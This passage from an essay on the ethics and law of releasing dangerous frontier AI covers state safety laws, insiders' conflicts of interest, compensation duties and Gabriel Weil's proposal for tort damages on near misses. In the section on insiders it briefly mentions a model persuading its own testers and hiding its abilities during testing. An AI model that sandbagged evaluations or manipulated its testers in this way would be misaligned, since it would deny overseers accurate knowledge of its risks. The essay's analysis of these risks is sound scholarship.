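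Three American states have begun to limit the companies' discretion. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York's law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. Developers still write their own frameworks, although publishing them exposes them to criticism and makes them harder to abandon quietly.

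Illinois goes further with a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits are valuable because they can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but they don't settle whether the rules allow too much risk.

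### Are utilitarians a special danger?

Money isn't the only interest that can distort a judgment. Häggström suspects that Dario Amodei is driven more by glory and ambition than by profit, and warns that high intelligence doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. He elsewhere calls this kind of speculation about a person's psychology fraught, but the general point is sound, because someone who would never endanger the public for money might do it to save the world.

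AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes a much stronger charge. It contends that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being across all sentient beings. If AI systems could one day feel far more pleasure than people can, this view might imply that they should replace us. The essay doesn't accuse particular employees of wanting that, and concedes that perhaps none do. But it argues that some utilitarians would risk human extinction to keep open the chance of a vast, blissful population of AIs, and that the government should treat their influence as an insider threat.

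The evidence for this is thin. The essay relies heavily on personal and professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, but many people in that movement aren't strict utilitarians. It also cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. That is one person's impression, and the essay doesn't identify any release decision that such beliefs changed.

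In November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, wrote a widely read post on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable, however much good the money might do. Yudkowsky's essay gives utilitarians a reason to agree, since they have as much cause as anyone to distrust a calculation that justifies what they already want to do. But FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a utilitarian and a major donor to the movement, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Utilitarians can accept firm rules and may still break them when billions of dollars are at stake.

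The charge also raises a problem for threshold deontologists. Counting future people normally makes a utilitarian far more cautious about extinction, but that caution disappears if happy AIs would take humanity's place, because the future wouldn't be lost. If the happiness of trillions of AIs counted in full towards the threshold, it could outweigh eight billion deaths at any *k* that anyone has proposed. A threshold deontologist can avoid this by insisting, as Moore did, that averting something horrible counts for much more than making others well off. The essay's worry applies as much to someone who rejects that restriction as it does to utilitarians.

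### What insiders know

The obvious argument for letting companies decide is that they know the most. Amodei has written that people who don't build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. An outsider who has never trained a model may indeed not know which failures are realistic. Häggström replies that if working in the laboratory has given Amodei a reason to think the danger is small, he owes the public a concrete explanation of that reason. Similarly, when a surgeon is accused of negligence in court, the surgeon may explain the operation and other surgeons may testify for either side, but the jury decides the verdict.

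Unlike surgeons, insiders may also be misled by the system they are judging, and could be misled more than anyone else. Häggström points out that a company's testers have to use a model before anyone knows whether it is safe. If the model is dangerously good at persuasion, it would be reckless to assume that the testers are immune. A model might also hide its abilities during testing.

Outside judges have interests of their own. In the bargaining experiments, plaintiffs and defendants read the same testimony differently, so we shouldn't expect a campaigner against AI to be neutral just because the company isn't. Politicians may want their country to lead in AI or want campaign money from the industry. A regulator who approves a disaster will take the blame for it, but few people will blame one who delays a cure, because the patients who die waiting won't know it could have saved them.

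Those deaths matter. If the firm's drugs would save twenty thousand people over two years, a review that delayed them by three months could lead to about 2,500 deaths. That is a strong argument for a quick review with a deadline, and for letting drug researchers use the system under supervision in the meantime, but a weaker one for having no review, because the people who estimated the deaths from delay also want to release the system.

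### Three remedies

One remedy is to fix the limit in advance, as Koessler and colleagues propose. The 1995 experiment suggests why this would help, since people who made their estimates before learning their roles found it easier to agree. But an AI company always knows that it is a developer, and it can later change a limit it set itself. A legislature is closer to the participants who read the case before learning their roles, especially if it acts before a product has customers and lobbyists. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, and note that American nuclear regulators have consulted the public on theirs.

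A fixed limit doesn't help if the company can adjust its estimate of the risk to fit, so someone else should check the estimate. How honest that check is depends heavily on who hires the checker. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI risk is much harder to measure than pollution, but the incentives are similar, so states that want honest audits shouldn't let developers choose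 their auditors.

The remaining remedy is to set a higher threshold for anyone with a stake in the outcome. Suppose we expect an interested firm to overstate the benefits by a factor of two and understate the risk by the same factor. Its ratio of lives saved to expected deaths is then four times too high, so if *k* is 50, the firm should have to show a ratio of 200. Nagel's demand for extreme certainty has a similar effect without setting a number. But nobody knows the right correction for a given firm, and a dishonest firm that expects one can inflate its figures to offset it. A higher threshold is therefore most useful to a board that is worried about its own bias, or where no outside judge is available. Such a board could also ask its staff to write out the strongest case against release, as the business students did with their own weaknesses.

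Rules can let a firm halt a release on its own authority but require an outsider's agreement before it goes ahead. A company that holds back a profitable product is acting against its own interest, so its judgment that the danger is too great is much easier to believe than its judgment that the danger is worth it.

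## What is owed to the people endangered if a threshold is met?

Suppose the law sets *k* at 20, and an outside judge agrees that the firm's release would save twenty people for each expected death. The firm may then go ahead, but it may still owe something to the people it endangers. Many threshold deontologists think that an overridden constraint leaves a moral remainder. The permissible act still infringes someone's right, and that person can ask for things that someone without the right could not.

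### Two ways to save ten thousand people

Johnson argues for a remainder by comparing two rescues. Claudia, a wealthy entrepreneur, saves 10,000 lives by giving a million dollars to a charity. Janik has to stop a bomb that will kill 10,001 people, but the detonator is inside an innocent bystander, who will die if he removes it. Each rescue saves 10,000 lives on balance, and Johnson supposes that morality requires both. We would admire Claudia if she acted eagerly and felt proud, but we would worry about Janik's character if he did the same. We expect him to hesitate, to mourn, and perhaps to memorialize the woman he killed.

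It is hard to name what Janik should feel. Regret is too general, since anyone who hears about the bomb can feel it. Bernard Williams wrote about the "agent-regret" of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, but the driver, unlike Janik, didn't choose what he did. Ordinary remorse implies that Janik should have acted differently. Johnson therefore borrows "tragic-remorse", a mix of guilt, shame, pride and anguish, from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze, whose example is a prime minister who abhors torture but orders it to stop a ticking bomb. De Wijze thinks the prime minister does wrong in order to do right, while Johnson keeps the emotion but denies that the act is wrong.

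This is Johnson's answer to Alexander's charge that threshold deontologists treat people as "expendable resources" once enough is at stake. Janik has to mourn the bystander because he compromised her dignity, even though he did what he should have done, whereas Claudia has no reason to mourn her million dollars, which were an expendable resource.

A consequentialist could reply that the only reason we want people to feel terrible about killing is that people who kill cheerfully are dangerous. Even if Johnson's explanation is better, the bystander gets nothing from Janik's remorse. If Janik felt none, he would be open to criticism and fail to respect her fully, but on Johnson's view the killing would still be permissible.

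Johnson doesn't think an absolutist could make up for letting the 10,001 people die by feeling tragic-remorse, since their fate could never have changed her decision. The bystander might say something similar about Janik. Janik can truthfully answer that the bystander's life would have decided the matter if only five people had been in danger, but his answer would be better if her right still made a difference to what he does now. Johnson adds that reparations are often appropriate. They are more promising than remorse, especially for a company, which can publish a sad statement at almost no cost.

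### What the right still requires

The bystander's right can affect how Janik acts even if it doesn't forbid him to act. If he has time for a slower operation that she would survive, he has to perform it, however difficult it is for him. Likewise, the firm should choose the least dangerous release that achieves the good that justifies it, and should give up substantial profit to make the release safer.

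The firm should also warn people so they can protect themselves. A hospital that knows the system might fail can keep enough staff to manage without it. After the release, the firm has to keep disclosing accidents and near misses as it learns of them. On October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a new US federal task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. If publishing a flaw would help attackers, the firm may have to tell officials first and the public later.

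The permission also ends when the emergency does, as Walzer thought Britain's did once it had other ways to fight Germany. If somebody develops equally good drugs without the system, the firm has to withdraw the system, so it has to remain able to do that. This is a strong reason not to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because nobody can recall the copies.

### The ship and the dock

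The remaining duty is compensation. The classic legal example is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm came up. By the time the crew had finished, the wind was blowing at 50 miles per hour and no tug could come. They kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing the ropes as they wore through, while the waves threw the hull against the dock and did $500 of damage. The court found that the crew had acted prudently and that leaving would have been reckless, but it still made the ship's owner pay.

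The majority ruled this way because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". If the ropes had snapped without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The majority compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food to stay alive but should pay for it when he can. Two judges dissented because they thought that anyone who builds a dock and does business with ships accepts the risk of storms. They also couldn't see why replacing a worn rope with a stronger one should create a debt, when using the stronger rope from the start would not have.

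The majority's view closely fits a threshold deontologist's idea of a permissible infringement. It may also encourage the firm, because saving a ship is a commercial interest, and that interest justified damaging someone else's property without asking. Perhaps a company could also endanger people's lives to save itself, and pay for any deaths.

But suppose a watchman is asleep in a hut on the dock, and the hull will crush the hut if the ship stays. The captain may not keep the ship there and compensate the watchman's widow afterward. The ship and the dock are both property, and $500 leaves the dock's owner about as well off as before. No payment can do that for the watchman, and a shipowner's financial loss isn't the kind of loss that can outweigh a death. If the captain can wake the watchman in time for him to walk away, only the dock is in danger, and the captain may stay.

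It would be fair for taxpayers to cover some of the compensation for a release that mainly served the public, though the firm's profits should be used first. The ship's owner got the whole benefit of staying at the dock, but much of the benefit of the firm's release goes to patients. The Minnesota court noted that the public, too, must pay for private property it takes out of necessity.

### Paying people for a risk

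In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick gave two reasons against letting people infringe any right they like, provided they compensate the victim. The first is that people would live in fear. If strangers could break your arm whenever they liked as long as they paid you fairly for it, you would dread it, and if nobody ever did it, nobody would compensate you for the dread. The second is that compensation leaves the victim no better off than before, so the person who infringes the right keeps all the gains. If he had needed her agreement, she could have bargained for a share.

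Nozick also thought that we could owe compensation to the person we stop. If we forbid someone with epilepsy to drive because he might have a seizure, those of us who are safer as a result should make up for his disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis. We owe nothing to someone whom we forbid to play Russian roulette on his neighbors. An AI company that is stopped is unlike the driver, who loses something that almost everyone else may do and that he needs for an ordinary life. Patients who must wait longer for a drug have a much better claim to help than the company does.

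The firm could instead pay everyone for the risk before the release. At $10 million per life, that comes to $1.25 each, or $10 billion for the whole world. A large company could afford that. But if the disaster happened, the million people killed would each have received $1.25 for their lives, without having agreed to the exchange.

Larger risks soon become impossible to pay for. At the same price, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would cost $1 million per person, or $8,000 trillion, more than 70 times the world's annual output.

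### Damages for near misses

After an extinction, there would be no company to pay compensation, no court to order it, and nobody left to receive it or to feel tragic-remorse. Under ordinary liability, a company would therefore face an enormous bill for killing a thousand people and, perversely, none for killing everyone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil tries to solve this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law lets people sue for injuries. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he described extinction as "practically non-compensable", along with any disaster that would destroy the legal system or cost more than a company and its insurers could pay. The firm's disaster would cost too much, since a million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, and Weil understood that insurance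 policies top out at around $10 billion.

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. In Weil's example, a system has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The expected death toll is 100 from the first risk plus 8,000 from the second. At $10 million per life, the developer has imposed $81 billion of risk, for which nobody could ever collect damages in the ordinary way.

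The damages also have to reflect how often near misses happen. If a release imposes an uncollectable risk worth *E* dollars and has a probability *q* of leading to one near miss, the court should add

*E* / *q*

to the bill, so that the developer expects to pay *E*. For the firm's release, *E* is $10 billion:

| Chance of a near miss | Extra damages |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion |
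| 1% | $1 trillion |
| 0.1% | $10 trillion |

In the bottom row, a near miss is no more likely than the disaster, and the damages are as impossible to collect as they would be after the disaster. The method works only if near misses are much more common than disasters.

A major attraction of Weil's proposal is that the government doesn't need to know how to make an AI system safe. He wants immediate release to be so expensive that a developer who sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction waits six months for better safety tools. Juries would have to estimate the risk after hearing rival experts, but he thinks rough estimates are good enough if they aren't consistently too high or too low. The law would have to change first, because American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages.

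For threshold deontologists, the scheme also works like a *k* of 1, because it makes the developer treat other people's deaths as a cost of its own, with no extra weight for causing them. A firm that expected to earn $11 billion from a release could go ahead despite $10 billion in expected damages for a thousand expected deaths, though no profit could justify those deaths. Damages are a reasonable way to pay what the firm owes, but paying them doesn't make the release permissible.

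### Would it work?

Weil accepts that the proposal has limits. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, he writes that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. A developer might also remove the warnings but leave the danger, for instance by training a system to avoid small, visible mistakes. In an online discussion, Weil therefore proposed limiting the extra damages to cases where the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also make the catastrophe less likely.

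The most detailed criticism comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which defends liability for negligence. Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under a negligence rule it has some reason, because a jury might find a careful developer not liable. Weil's extra damages would also give it a reason, but only if a near miss came first.

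Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing more liability than it can pay may "gamble for resurrection", racing ahead with something even riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive. Liability can also discourage companies from investigating dangers, since people who sue them may use their own records against them. That is particularly bad if disclosure is part of what they owe the public. Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers who fail to look for harms or to hire independent investigators, but he doubts that this would be enough and concludes that regulators must be able to act before any harm occurs. In 2024 he argued that tort law was a better way to regulate AI than detailed rules, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

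He is right about catastrophes, but his case for negligence is weaker as an account of what a firm owes the people it hurts. The crew of the *Reynolds* weren't negligent, but the ship's owner still had to pay. If a firm passes the threshold and takes every reasonable precaution, a negligence rule leaves its victims with nothing, as though the firm had infringed no right of theirs. Strict liability fits the moral remainder much better. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI developers to people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Such people must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were.

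Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would discourage valuable releases, because a developer would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit went to other people. A public subsidy could correct this, though he thinks legislatures are unlikely to create one. Weil accepts that some safety rules may be worthwhile, as long as they don't stop injured people from suing, so the two disagree less about regulation than it may seem.

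### Insurance, bonds and the law in 2026

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay victims, and an insurer has a reason to inspect a developer before covering it. But insurers have been pulling back from AI, as Allen (2026) describes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that the leading AI companies fund a mutual insurer, which would enforce safety standards and have members review each other's incidents. The idea is promising because a company that must help pay for its rivals' accidents has a reason to object when they are careless.

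A simpler option is a bond. The developer deposits money before the release and loses some of it after a near miss, so the money is available even if the company later goes bankrupt. But forfeiting the bond would be useless if everyone dies, since the developer would lose everything else anyway.

Lawmakers were moving away from liability in 2025. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. California adopted SB 53, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law doesn't focus on making companies liable for the harm their systems cause, unlike an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

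In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies, as Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*. He and others in the administration's circle argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that the existing law might be too weak, and that courts have hardly begun to decide how careful developers must be or how to divide responsibility between developers and users.

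In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. Third parties matter most here because people who never bought or used an AI system have no contract with its developer and no chance to refuse the risk. A right to sue would help those who survived an accident, but a developer that imposes a risk of extinction has to provide what it owes third parties before it releases the system.
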